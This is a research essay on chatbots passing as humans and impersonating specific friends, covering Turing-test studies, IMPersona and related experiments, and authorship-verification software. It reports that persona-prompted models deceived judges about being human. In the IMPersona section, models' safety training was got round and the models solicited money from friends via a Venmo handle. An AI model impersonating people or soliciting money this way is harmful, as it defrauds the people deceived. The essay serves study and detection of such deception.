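In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford ran controlled tests of PARRY, a script with built-in hostility that imitated a patient with paranoia. *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY chose its replies.

The program first compared each message with stored patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. Malevolent messages included insults ("You are mentally ill"), questions about the patient's sex life and threats of electric shocks. The program also kept three variables called fear, anger and mistrust. Threats raised fear, insults raised anger, and mistrust rose with either. Benevolent or neutral messages lowered all three.

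PARRY then picked a prepared reply from a list that suited the current values. After an insult, when anger was high and the other two variables were moderate, it chose from a list of hostile replies such as "Do you know what you are doing?" If the program recognised nothing in a message, it could ask what the interviewer meant, continue with the current topic or start a new one. Unlike MGonz, PARRY had a kind of memory, because its anger depended on how the interviewer had treated it earlier in the conversation.

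Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a real paranoid patient by teletype. Nobody told them beforehand that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts, one with PARRY and one with a patient, to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. Colby and Hilf also sent the same pairs to 100 computer scientists, in case psychiatrists didn't know what to look for in a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong, so both groups did about as well as they would have by guessing.

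Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) reproduces some of the comments that the psychiatrists taped during the interviews. One psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied, "No one has any power over gangsters." The psychiatrist recognised this as a non sequitur, but suggested that the patient had become too defensive about the underworld to answer directly. A few turns earlier, PARRY had answered "How do you mean?" with "Shouldn't I be?", which makes no sense, and the psychiatrist thought his own question hadn't worked very well. Another interviewer, who had a milder version of the program, called it a "terse, guarded guy".

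These comments are the best direct evidence that recipients use a character to explain away a program's mistakes. The interviewers were experts on the kind of person PARRY imitated, and they drew on that expertise to excuse its mistakes. However, they had not been warned that they might be interviewing a program, though some suspected that the computer was doing more than passing on messages. A colleague, Sylvia Weber, also helped the program by retyping any of the interviewers' messages that contained spelling mistakes before PARRY received them.

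Colby's team also built RANDOM-PARRY, which used the same replies but chose them at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it, and the team sent out the transcripts paired with interviews of real patients. Of the 69 psychiatrists who answered, 34 identified the program correctly.

Readers couldn't pick out RANDOM-PARRY, even though its replies fit the messages only by luck. This seems at first to count against the idea that insults work because they only have to answer the last message. Colby concluded instead that a test a random program can pass is a weak test, and he had good reason to. When his team asked psychiatrists to rate the replies on several scales, they rated RANDOM-PARRY as more bizarre than the patients and worse at understanding language, with the ordinary PARRY in between. Readers could evidently see that something was wrong with the replies,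 but they couldn't tell whether a machine or a patient had produced them.

Raters also scored PARRY higher than the real patients for anger, mistrust and suspiciousness. The imitation was exaggerated, but this didn't help anyone identify the program.

Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY's grasp of language and ideas was too limited to pass a stricter test, in which the judges would ideally know both psychiatry and computing and conduct the interviews themselves. A reader of a transcript can't ask follow-up questions, so the experiment couldn't test whether hostility helps a program refuse them. It also couldn't separate the effect of hostility from that of illness, because people make allowances for a frightened patient that they wouldn't make for a rude stranger.

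### Excuses without hostility

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that won a contest at the University of Reading in 2014, had a persona that excused its mistakes without being hostile. Its creators presented it as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine. The boy's age explained what he didn't know, his nationality explained his English, and both made his changes of subject seem natural. The chatbot convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human.

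Maki Naro, who tried the program for Popular Science, found that it dodged questions, gave vague answers and repeated his words back to him. He called the boy's background a crutch, and objected that plenty of thirteen-year-olds and people who speak English as a second language can hold a conversation. His complaint is fair, and it applies to the judges as much as to the program. A character excuses only the mistakes that a recipient expects from that kind of person, and recipients who know many such people will probably excuse fewer. Somebody would have had to enter the same program with the persona of an adult native speaker to find out how much the biography helped.

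### Sassy, sardonic and shy programs

In modern Turing tests, judges can question the program themselves, and researchers can set its manner by changing a few lines of instructions. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) tried 45 combinations of model, instructions and temperature, the setting for how randomly the model picks its words. Volunteers on a public website talked to one partner for up to five minutes, then decided whether it was human.

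The most successful instructions, code-named Dragon, told the model that it was young and "kind of sassy", and that it might flatter the judge a bit or make fun of them. They told it to write bluntly, in lower case, with the occasional swear word, and never to use a full sentence when a word or two would do. It was also supposed to be bad at maths and happy to admit that it didn't know much.

Dragon therefore had several of MGonz's advantages, including short replies, freedom to tease and an excuse for ignorance. However, it could not be as nasty, because the website's filter blocked abusive messages.

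| Program | Judged human | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the Dragon instructions | 50% | 855 |
| The same, with fewer spelling mistakes | 35% | 57 |
| The same, at a lower temperature | 30% | 80 |
| GPT-3.5 with the Dragon instructions | 14% | 28 |
| "Sardonic" instructions, first version | 29–35% | 573 |
| "Sardonic" instructions, second version | 20–24% | 326 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 171 |
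| Real humans | 66% | 793 |

Judges believed the sardonic programs much less often than Dragon, so sarcasm alone wasn't enough. The sassy personality wasn't enough either, since it scored anywhere from 14% to 50% depending on the model, its temperature and its spelling. Some of these figures come from very few conversations, because the website automatically gave more games to the programs that were doing best. Jones and Bergen also found that small edits to the instructions had effects they couldn't predict. Dragon, for example, was a slightly less informal version of a program that had scored 39%.

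ELIZA was evasive but not insulting, and about one judge in five took it for a human. Jones and Bergen suggest that it benefited from lacking a modern chatbot's wordy helpfulness, and report that some judges thought it was "too bad" to be a current AI. The judges expected a machine to be helpful, so a program could seem more human by being unhelpful, without being rude. The benefit was small, however, and only 15% of judges playing their first game took ELIZA for a human.

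Jones and Bergen report that some judges decided a partner was a machine because it was too polite, helpful or friendly, or because it avoided offensive language. Some decided this because the partner was too rude or defensive. Some judges also thought a partner was human because it refused to cooperate.

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used nearly the same Dragon instructions with 500 paid participants. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, ELIZA in 22% and real humans in 67%. GPT-3.5 reached 50%, up from 14% with that personality the year before. When judges decided that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or a human was a machine, they mostly said that the partner was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. Evasiveness can also make a real human seem like a machine. One judge was 100% confident that a human was an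 AI, partly because this person "wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up".

The three-party test, where judges compare a program directly with a human, gives clearer evidence against evasiveness. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that judges were most accurate when they based their verdicts on what a partner didn't know or on how directly it handled questions. One judge complained that a partner always answered with another question. ELIZA won 23% of these contests. A partner who dodges questions is easier to notice when a human is answering the same questions on the other half of the screen.

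The same experiment shows that a program doesn't need hostility to succeed. GPT-4.5 passed 73% of the time with the shy, slangy persona, which didn't call for insults, and 36% of the time when it was told only to convince the judge that it was human. Jones and Bergen later repeated the test with fifteen-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. They report that three systems reached at least 50% across the project. One was GPT-4.5, another was Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which scored 56% with the same persona in the five-minute tests, and the third was presumably GPT-5.

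Short conversations probably favour evasive programs. *Human or Not?* (2023) describes an online game that recorded over 10 million conversations in its first month. Players who were talking to a bot mistook it for a human about 40% of the time. Conversations were limited to two minutes, and a program could use up much of that by dodging two or three questions. GPT-4 passed only 21% of the time when Jones and Bergen gave it one of the game's sets of instructions in their five-minute test. The tests also differed in other ways. For instance, players in the game had to spend part of their time convincing the other side that they were human.

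### Whether machines really are more polite

Machines do seem to be polite, as people expect, unless they are told to behave otherwise. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compared comments by AI agents with human comments in online discussions, using software that scores text for toxicity, or how likely it is to be uncivil or harmful. The AI comments scored lower for toxicity and higher for positive language, even when the agents had personas. Comments by agents with personas didn't differ significantly from human ones in length or in the use of words like "I".

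The researchers also checked whether the agents would adopt the tone of the people around them. In threads that already contained more human comments, the agents' comments became slightly more toxic and slightly less positive, but most of the difference between agents and people remained. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) trained software to tell human replies on social media from model-written ones. The software would be right only 50% of the time if the imitation were perfect, but the paper reports systematic differences.

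A recipient can reasonably treat an insult as a sign of a human, at least when the alternative is a program that somebody set up carelessly. But an operator can remove a program's politeness with one line of instructions, as Jones and Bergen did when they told GPT-4 to swear. Some judges in the three-party test asked their partners to say something taboo, apparently expecting a machine to refuse, but this works only if the operator hasn't anticipated it.

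### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied hostility alone. Jones and Bergen did vary single features, but those were spelling mistakes and temperature. Dragon was cheeky, but it was also brief, used slang and professed ignorance, and any of these might explain its success. PARRY's anger came with delusions about gangsters. In the MGonz case, the user was also taken by surprise and chatting in private, and there was no polite version for comparison.

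A proper test would compare two versions of one program with the same persona, knowledge and reply length, only one of which insulted people. The explanations predict different results. If insults work by hiding a lack of memory, they should help a script a lot but a language model hardly at all, since a language model can take the whole conversation into account. If they work because people expect machines to be polite, they should help both, but mainly with recipients who have used a polite chatbot. If they work by making people angry, they should work best on the recipients who get most upset.

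The obstacle is partly ethical, because a realistic version would have to abuse people who hadn't agreed to it and didn't know they were in an experiment. Jones and Bergen had added their filter to protect participants from abuse.

### A rude stranger and a rude friend

All these tests measured whether a program could pass for a human, or in PARRY's case a human patient. Hostility is much less useful to an impersonation bot, which has to pass for one particular person.

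Insults from a friend can seem out of character because you have years of messages without them, whereas a stranger may always be insulting. The vice president at BBN could put the replies down to Bobrow's bad mood, an excuse that would work for almost anybody, but it only had to last for a few lines on a Saturday morning. His anger ended the deception because it made him ring Bobrow and demand an explanation, but the man at Drake had nobody to ring. Emotion may stop people from examining the words on the screen, but between friends it also gives them a reason to get in touch some other way.

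The other advantages also shrink when a program impersonates a friend. Friends quarrel about things like what happened last Christmas, so the program needs some memory of shared events even to insult you convincingly. Refusing to say where the two of you met would also make you suspicious, whereas a stranger who won't say where he grew up just seems unfriendly.

Hostility helps a chatbot when the person it imitates is hostile. If your brother has answered every message for ten years with mockery, a chatbot's usual politeness would give it away. The operator still has to get the amount of hostility right. PARRY was angrier than the patients it imitated, and judges in the 2024 test complained of forced personas. A relative would presumably notice that kind of exaggeration sooner than a stranger. Models that imitate a particular person can also sound too enthusiastic.

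How much rudeness is normal also varies between groups. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party Turing test in Finland, and raises the question of whether a model that passes in one social world would pass in another. The same question applies to families and groups of friends.

When a chatbot impersonates someone, mild evasiveness is less likely than abuse to give it away, because most people are more often busy than insulting. It can avoid a question with "Can't talk now, in a meeting" as effectively as with an insult, and nearly everyone has sent a message like that. This wouldn't help much in a Turing test, where the judge has set aside five minutes for the conversation, but a friend will usually wait until the evening for an answer.

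In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones advises people to be much less confident that strangers online are human. A stranger's manners don't help you judge, since a rude stranger and a polite one could equally well be programs. A sudden change in a friend's manner is a useful clue. If the friend who wrote "sorry, mad week!!" answered a question about Saturday with "ah type something interesting or shut up", you might first think you had upset them, and then you would probably ring them to find out.

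## Experiments on people who know the target

Few researchers have tested impersonation bots on people who know the target. The target has to hand over years of private messages, and enough of their friends have to agree to act as judges. Most of these experiments are small, and the target is often one of the researchers.

### Early attempts

One of the first such experiments used GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Personalizing Chatbots With Messages From Social Media Applications* (2023) describes how Siavash Hassibi fine-tuned it on about 40,000 messages from two years of chats with a school friend, "Ben", on the chat service Discord. The fine-tuned model could write messages as either of them. Seven people who knew both read samples and said whether each one imitated Siavash or Ben. They were right 94 times out of 140, or 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper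 puts the probability of doing that well by luck at 0.003%, but this calculation treats the 140 answers as independent, even though they came from seven people answering the same 20 questions.

The bot had evidently picked up something of each writer. But the judges only had to choose between two people, and a mention of the right computer game might have been enough. Hassibi had also selected the most coherent samples. Many of the other replies were strings of phrases that made no sense, so nobody would have mistaken the bot for Siavash for long.

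Another early test used a public figure as its target, the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best. Judges saw all five answers and tried to find the real one, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs who took part did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary research participants were close to chance.

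In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) ran a similar test inside a company, where employees had to tell their CEO's answers from those of an AI trained on the CEO's earlier communications. The employees identified the AI's answers correctly 59% of the time, which Choudhury and colleagues call somewhat better than chance. A CEO's messages to staff are probably closer to a language model's default prose than a friend's texts are, so the CEO may have been easy to imitate.

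### How IMPersona worked

IMPersona, run by Shi and colleagues, was the largest of the experiments with friends and relatives. It had 12 targets and 114 participants, each of whom already knew the target they were tested on. A participant chatted for three minutes with either the target or a bot imitating the target, then said which it was and rated the partner from 1 ("definitely AI") to 7 ("definitely human"). The participants knew what the study was about, and after every chat they learned whether their partner had been the target or the bot.

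Each chat started from one of 120 prepared topics. Some, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, tested style and needed little personal knowledge. Others were about the target's own experiences, such as a favourite vacation. The bots' replies appeared at the target's typing speed, with random pauses, so that timing wouldn't give them away.

Shi and colleagues only prompted the three large commercial models, GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They fine-tuned a much smaller model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on the target's real replies, using 500 examples, 4,000 examples or the full archive (about 13,000 on average).

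Most of the bots also had a three-level memory. A language model wrote short notes on what happened in the target's old conversations, merged related notes, such as those on several quiz tournaments, and summarized the merged notes under headings like "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". During a chat, a separate program looked through the headings, opened the relevant ones and passed up to seven notes to the model that wrote the reply. Shi and colleagues designed this memory because ordinary retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated facts.

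| Partner | Conversations | Pass rate | Rating on style topics | Rating on personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5.41% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 12.50% | 1.77 | 2.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25.00% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 examples | 94 | 25.43% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 examples | 111 | 35.14% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, full data, no memory | 93 | 42.11% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
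| Llama, full data, ordinary retrieval | 48 | 40.81% | 2.97 | 3.94 |
| Llama, full data, three-level memory | 108 | 44.44% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 285 | 70.53% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The first five bots in the table had the three-level memory. With 500 examples, the small Llama model did as well as the best prompted model, and with the full archive it did far better.

It is less certain how much the memory helped. It raised the pass rate from 42.11% to 44.44%, but each figure has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The rating on personal topics rose from 3.50 to 4.17, which could also be due to chance, and the rating on style topics fell slightly. Shi and colleagues noticed that the bots sometimes inserted a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong.

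### Why the real people's score matters

The real targets passed only 70.53% of the time. In the other chats, someone who knew them decided they were a program. A perfect imitation would therefore also have scored about 71%, so the best bot's 44% is much closer to the maximum than it looks.

The figure also reflects how suspicious the participants were. Only 285 of about 1,000 chats were with the real person, so anyone who kept count would have learned that "AI" was the more likely answer. But accuracy didn't change significantly from round to round, so perhaps few participants kept count.

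Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, separates how suspicious judges are from how well they can tell two things apart. Suppose each chat leaves the judge with an impression of how much the partner resembled the friend. Impressions from chats with the real friend follow a bell curve, and impressions from chats with the bot follow an equally wide curve with a lower average. The judge answers "friend" whenever the impression passes some threshold.

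The friend's pass rate of 70.53% puts the threshold 0.54 standard deviations below the centre of the friend's curve, and the bot's pass rate of 44.44% puts it 0.14 standard deviations above the centre of the bot's curve. The centres are therefore 0.68 standard deviations apart, so the curves overlap heavily.

A recipient at home has a much lower threshold for accepting a message as real. If people doubted only one real friend in a hundred, the same curves imply that the best bot would pass 95% of the time, the Claude bot 87% and the GPT-4o bot 57%. A bot that judges catch more than half the time when warned could therefore still get past almost everyone who isn't looking for one. These figures are calculated, not measured, and a request for money would presumably raise the threshold again.

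### Typical mistakes

The prompted bots mostly failed on tone. GPT-4o and o1 wrote polished, professional replies even though their prompts included a sample of the target's casual chat. Asked whether college had been worth it, o1 wrote three paragraphs that included "the occasional grimace at my bank statements". Claude was better at abbreviations and emoji but got the mood wrong. In one chat about fake excuses for skipping a group event, it brought up a Christmas party, said it regretted missing it and added that it had looked "pretty epic". The participant guessed it was an AI because the friend never sounded that enthusiastic.

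The fine-tuned bots matched the target's tone, but they jumped to new topics or reversed an opinion in the middle of a conversation. Shi and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, because real text chats are full of jumps caused by events that the messages don't mention.

Friends sometimes excused contradictions and unfamiliar details. The prepared topic for one chat was which class the target had regularly skipped but still passed. The bot first wrote that it had skipped an insane number of classes, then that it had skipped homework but no classes, so its answer was none. The participant gave it 7 out of 7 because its contempt for humanities classes was just like the friend's. Another bot, which had no memory, mentioned buying and selling a 4K camera. The participant couldn't remember the friend ever being into photography, but still gave the bot 6. The psychiatrists who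 interviewed PARRY explained away its non sequiturs in much the same way. A friend's unfamiliar hobby may need even less explaining, since most people have had one that some of their friends never heard about.

The commercial models' safety training didn't reliably prevent fraud. Many of the models refused when Shi and colleagues asked them directly to solicit money from the recipient. But when the instructions just included a handle for the payment app Venmo, the models asked for money without being told to. The researchers could eventually get all of them to solicit money.

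### Who noticed, and what they asked

Only two things significantly predicted how well participants spotted the bots: how often they texted with the target and how much experience they had with AI chatbots. Closeness to the target was not a significant predictor, and even siblings and good friends had trouble if they seldom texted each other. Someone who keeps in touch with the target by phone may know them very well and still have little idea how they text.

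Questions about the present exposed the bots most reliably. Shi and colleagues report that participants consistently caught them by asking about current events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their partner was and what it was like there. The models had no information about events after their training or about the target's surroundings. Participants needed no technical knowledge to ask such questions, and many came up naturally in conversation.

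Asking "Are you AI?" did not work because the bots stayed in persona and deflected the question. Tricks for making a chatbot drop its instructions did not work much better, partly because participants knew only old or famous ones.

Shi and colleagues don't say how many participants tried each kind of question, so "consistently" is hard to check. The advice about current events depends on the bots having no internet access. A bot that could search the news would have known about the halftime show, but it would still have to invent an answer about the weather outside the target's window, which a friend in the same town could check.

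The participants were mostly computer science students in their early twenties. Shi and colleagues argue that this made the test harder for the bots, and the effect of AI experience supports their argument. But some targets had only two judges, and a three-minute chat gives a fine-tuned bot little time to contradict itself.

### Can a bot beat a friend's impression?

Wellyanto and colleagues used people who impersonate their friends as a benchmark. In their game, an interrogator chats with two people at once, the target and an impostor. Both the interrogator and the impostor know the target, and the interrogator has up to ten minutes to decide which one is the target.

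They first ran the experiment with ten groups of three friends and no bots. The players discussed an invented emergency, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The interrogators found the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), barely better than chance. Those who got it wrong were still 72% confident on average. Friends are probably better at recognising each other than this result suggests, because anyone who asked a personal question unrelated to the topic lost the prize money for that round. The interrogators had to rely on style, personality and whatever facts came up in the discussion.

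Wellyanto and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to imitate the paper's lead author, without fine-tuning it. They tested the bot on 20 of his friends, who had known him for two to thirteen years. The friends expected a human impostor, and nobody told them that a program would be playing. When the bot and a human friend both imitated the author, interrogators chose the bot as the real author in 7 of 10 rounds. When the bot played against the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20.

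Both results could easily be due to chance. Ten flips of a fair coin split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, and twenty flips split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. The author was also at a disadvantage against his own bot, because he was typing in two chats at once while each copy of the bot had only one.

The result is at least consistent with IMPersona's. Under the signal detection model, judges who saw the real friend and IMPersona's best bot side by side would pick the friend 68% of the time, or 80% of the time against the Claude bot. Wellyanto's interrogators were right 65% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 82%, so Wellyanto's bot might have been as good as either of these or quite a bit better.

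When asked afterwards, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected an AI. The bot usually gave itself away by overdoing the author's style. It overused emoji, opened three messages with "Yo bruh" in the same format, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in a chat, when the author saves it for the end. One friend became suspicious when he called his chat partner incompetent and got no reaction, because the author would have pushed back.

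The bot was also weak on shared memories, though it had ten years of them to draw on. One friend recognised the real author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The bot had access to the same remark but didn't respond to it. It brought up the Temple of Dendur, an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, which left another friend wondering whether the author had ever been to New York.

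### Style and opinions

IMPersona found that fine-tuning worked better than prompting, and a study by Guo and colleagues helps to explain why. Friends of one volunteer preferred his or her real answers, while strangers often preferred an imitation. The strangers ranked answers from a bot with a memory of the volunteer's messages but no fine-tuning significantly above the real ones. The friends ranked the bots without fine-tuning worst of all.

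For example, one question asked whether the volunteer was drawn more to big cities or to the slower pace of small ones. The volunteer preferred big cities, saying that you meet all kinds of people there. The bot with memory and no fine-tuning also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted to slow down and enjoy the quiet of a small town. A friend might find that answer unlike the volunteer, even though a stranger could find it thoughtful.

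The fine-tuned bot without a memory had the opposite weakness, dodging the same question with a cheerful remark that both had their appeal. Across all the questions, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing matter, and memory helped most with opinions and preferences. Bots with both did best with the friends, though not as well as the volunteer.

### No test yet with a 2026 model

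Nobody appears to have repeated IMPersona or tested a model from 2026 on people who know the target. Even the experiments published in 2026 used models from 2024. Guo and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, and Wellyanto and colleagues used a version of Gemini that is no longer supported. Wellyanto's group also destroyed the message archive when the study ended, to protect the people in it, so they could not run the same experiment again.

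A more capable model is a better impersonator only if it can also stop sounding like an assistant. Strangers in Jones and Bergen's research found GPT-4.5 more convincing than GPT-4. But in IMPersona, the most capable models came last because their polish gave them away, and a small model with the right training beat them.

*TwinVoice* (2025) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5-Chat and Claude Sonnet 4, on whether they could pick out what a particular person had said from several options and whether they could write it themselves. GPT-5 scored the results. The models were better at the person's vocabulary and opinions than at their tone and memories. Tone also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet away in IMPersona, so the problem may persist. But GPT-5's scores can't replace the judgment of a friend who knows the person.

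### How much data and money it takes

Building a bot that could imitate a friend used to take a lot of work. In *Impersonating Gamers With GPT-2*, a security professional writing as nccdavid (2022) describes how he set out in 2019 to build a bot that could pass for a member of his Discord group. He had 45 megabytes of the group's dialogue. His first version, based on an older kind of model, answered "What do you want for christmas?" with "The answer." GPT-2 did much better, but his graphics card couldn't train the version he wanted, so he borrowed time on a university-style computing cluster, where training ran continuously for about ten days.

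Shi and colleagues say the computing for their fine-tuning cost less than $5. Wellyanto and colleagues' bot needed no training and cost 3.9 cents per model call.

The amount of text required has also become small. Many people would write 500 replies in a few weeks. In IMPersona, increasing the number of examples from 500 to 4,000 raised the pass rate of the bots with three-level memory by about ten percentage points, and increasing it to 13,000 added another nine. More data keeps helping, but each further gain takes much more of it. Very old messages may not help at all. As Guo and colleagues gave their bot more years of the volunteer's history, its wording came closer to the real answers up to about eight years and then got slightly worse, perhaps because the volunteer's writing had changed.

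Imitating someone's emails takes even less. In *Panza*, Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that writes emails in its user's style and found that 50 to 100 old emails were enough for a convincing imitation. Training usually took under an hour and could run on a single ordinary graphics card or a free online service. Readers could match the generated emails to the right author. Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that anyone with a few leaked emails could imitate the person who wrote them.

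But imitating someone is easier in an email than in a chat. Panza's user tells it what the message should say, such as asking Joanne to come to a meeting on Wednesday, and the program only supplies the style. Nobody interrupts to ask about a shared memory, such as a bachelor party. An operator who knows a few facts about the target can put them in the instruction, so the program doesn't need to have any stored.

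It also matters whom the target was writing to. An early version of Wellyanto and colleagues' bot used only the author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to his family, and was polite and reserved. Another version used only his messages from the dating app Tinder and flirted aggressively. Somebody who obtained only one of these sets would have a fair imitation of the author for one kind of recipient, but it would seem very strange to everybody else.

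The people a target writes to also have the target's messages. Hassibi downloaded the 40,000 Discord messages from his own account, and they included both his and Ben's halves of the conversation, so the same project could produce a bot for each of them. In the archive behind the Gemini bot, 2,949 other people wrote 61% of the 434,085 messages. Most of them are probably safe from imitation because the median conversation has only five messages, though the longest has 10,004.

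## Whether software can tell an imitation from the real author

An investigator can check a doubtful message against the same archive of writing that lets someone imitate a person. Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie during a cruise around the world, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but forensic linguists later found that the couple used them in grammatically different ways. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) cites this as one of several cases in which a murderer's imitation fooled some recipients for a time but failed a detailed analysis.

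Authorship verification software automates this kind of comparison between a text that the target certainly wrote and a text in doubt.

### How the software compares two texts

The software first converts each text into a style embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the text's style. LUAR, a program that several research groups use for this, was trained on Reddit posts to produce similar lists for posts by the same user and dissimilar lists for posts by different users. Nobody decides what each number stands for, so the program can't show which features of the writing, such as semicolons, led to its result.

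Next, the software measures how far apart the two lists are. It treats each list as an arrow and looks at the angle between the arrows. For embeddings a and b, the cosine distance is

distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, you multiply each number in a by the number in the same position in b and add up the results. |a| is the length of arrow a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and two at right angles have a distance of 1.

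Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), a · b is 12 + 12 = 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (5, 0), a · b is 15 and both lengths are again 5, so the distance is 1 − 15/25 = 0.4.

Finally, the software needs a threshold, which is set using pairs of texts whose authors are known. Gupta and Ishihara used Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They paired two reviews from each of 2,144 reviewers, made as many pairs of reviews by different people, and repeated this ten times with new random choices. The average distance was 0.1967 between reviews by the same person and 0.3713 between reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.2648 separated the two groups best, so two texts closer than that are treated as the work of one author.

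The groups overlap because a person's writing varies and different people sometimes write alike. If you pick one same-author pair and one different-author pair at random, the same-author pair will be closer 96% of the time. If both sets of distances follow bell curves, this means roughly one pair in ten falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

The threshold also applies only to one program and one kind of text. Gupta and Ishihara tried six embedding programs before choosing a version of LUAR, and one of the others had a threshold of 0.1212. A distance of 0.15 would therefore mean "same author" with LUAR and "different authors" with that other program.

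### Six language models on the scale

To make the imitations, Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 reviewers whose reviews resembled one another most, and split six reviews by each into two sets of three. They gave a language model one set and told it to write a new review in the same style about a different category of product. They did this with both sets, two versions of the instructions, and six models, which produced 2,400 imitations.

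| Texts compared | Mean cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Reviews by one of the 100 targets | 0.1313 |
| Two reviews by the same person, all reviewers | 0.1967 |
| *Threshold* | *0.2648* |
| Gemini 3 Pro's imitations and the target's reviews | 0.3003 |
| Two reviews by different people | 0.3713 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's imitations and the target's reviews | 0.3770 |
| GPT 5.2's | 0.4490 |
| DeepSeek 3.2's | 0.4835 |
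| Grok 4.1 Fast's | 0.4896 |

Imitations by Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about three-fifths of the way from the same-author average to the different-author average. Those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly beyond the different-author average, so they were about as far from the target's reviews as a stranger's reviews would be. The other models did worse. The sixth, GPT 5.2 Pro, averaged 0.4661 with simple instructions and 0.4505 with detailed ones.

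Some texts can pass even when the average is above the threshold. The software accepted 32.5% of Gemini's imitations as the target's own work, 2.5% of Claude's, 1.5% of Grok's and none from the other three models. It would have accepted all of the targets' real reviews, because Gupta and Ishihara had chosen only people whose reviews all fell within the threshold of one another. If strangers' reviews pass about one time in ten, as the overlap suggests, then every model except Gemini passed less often than strangers who weren't trying to imitate anyone.

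Detailed instructions about features such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary made little difference. They raised Gemini's pass rate from 29% to 36%, but Grok's distance from its targets increased from 0.4470 to 0.5323.

All six models date from January 2026 or earlier, and Gupta and Ishihara describe their results as a snapshot.

### Copied sentences

Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. Gupta and Ishihara compared each target's first three reviews with the other three and found 58 identical sentences across the 100 targets. When they compared Gemini's imitations with the reviews it had seen, they found 743 under the simple instructions and 690 under the detailed ones, even though the detailed instructions prohibited copying any sentences or phrases.

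Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. One reviewer had written, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". To measure this reuse, Gupta and Ishihara split each sentence into every run of three successive words. They then calculated the Jaccard score for pairs of sentences, which is the number of runs two sentences share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. The two Fitbit sentences share five runs, such as "the hard part", out of ten, so their score is 0.5. For each target, the researchers took the highest score of any pair of sentences. These highest scores averaged 0.33 between the real reviews and over 0.9 between Gemini's imitations and their samples.

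A style embedding can't distinguish copying from imitation, because a copied sentence is in the target's style. A plain text search can find copied sentences, so anyone who checks a suspicious message against an archive should use both methods.

Copying also works better for reviews than for conversation. A sentence like "happy with this purchase I would buy this again" fits almost any product, but few sentences from an old chat will answer a new question. The recipient may also be able to find the original sentence earlier in the thread. A Markov chain with a long memory has the same weakness, because it tends to copy its source text.

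The other models copied too little. GPT 5.2's imitations contained only two or three sentences from the samples, depending on the instructions, and most of the other counts were also below 58. Real reviewers repeat their pet phrases, even in reviews of different products, so a program that follows its instructions by never repeating the target's phrases doesn't write like the target.

### Who is easy to copy

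Some targets were easier to imitate than others. Gupta and Ishihara expected this might depend on how closely a person's reviews resemble one another (consistency) or how much they differ from everyone else's (distinctiveness).

The more a target's own reviews varied, the further the imitations were from them. The correlation (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for the two GPT models and Grok. For DeepSeek it was too weak to rule out chance. The distinctiveness of a target's style had no reliable effect for any model, so an unusual style neither protects people nor makes them easy to caricature.

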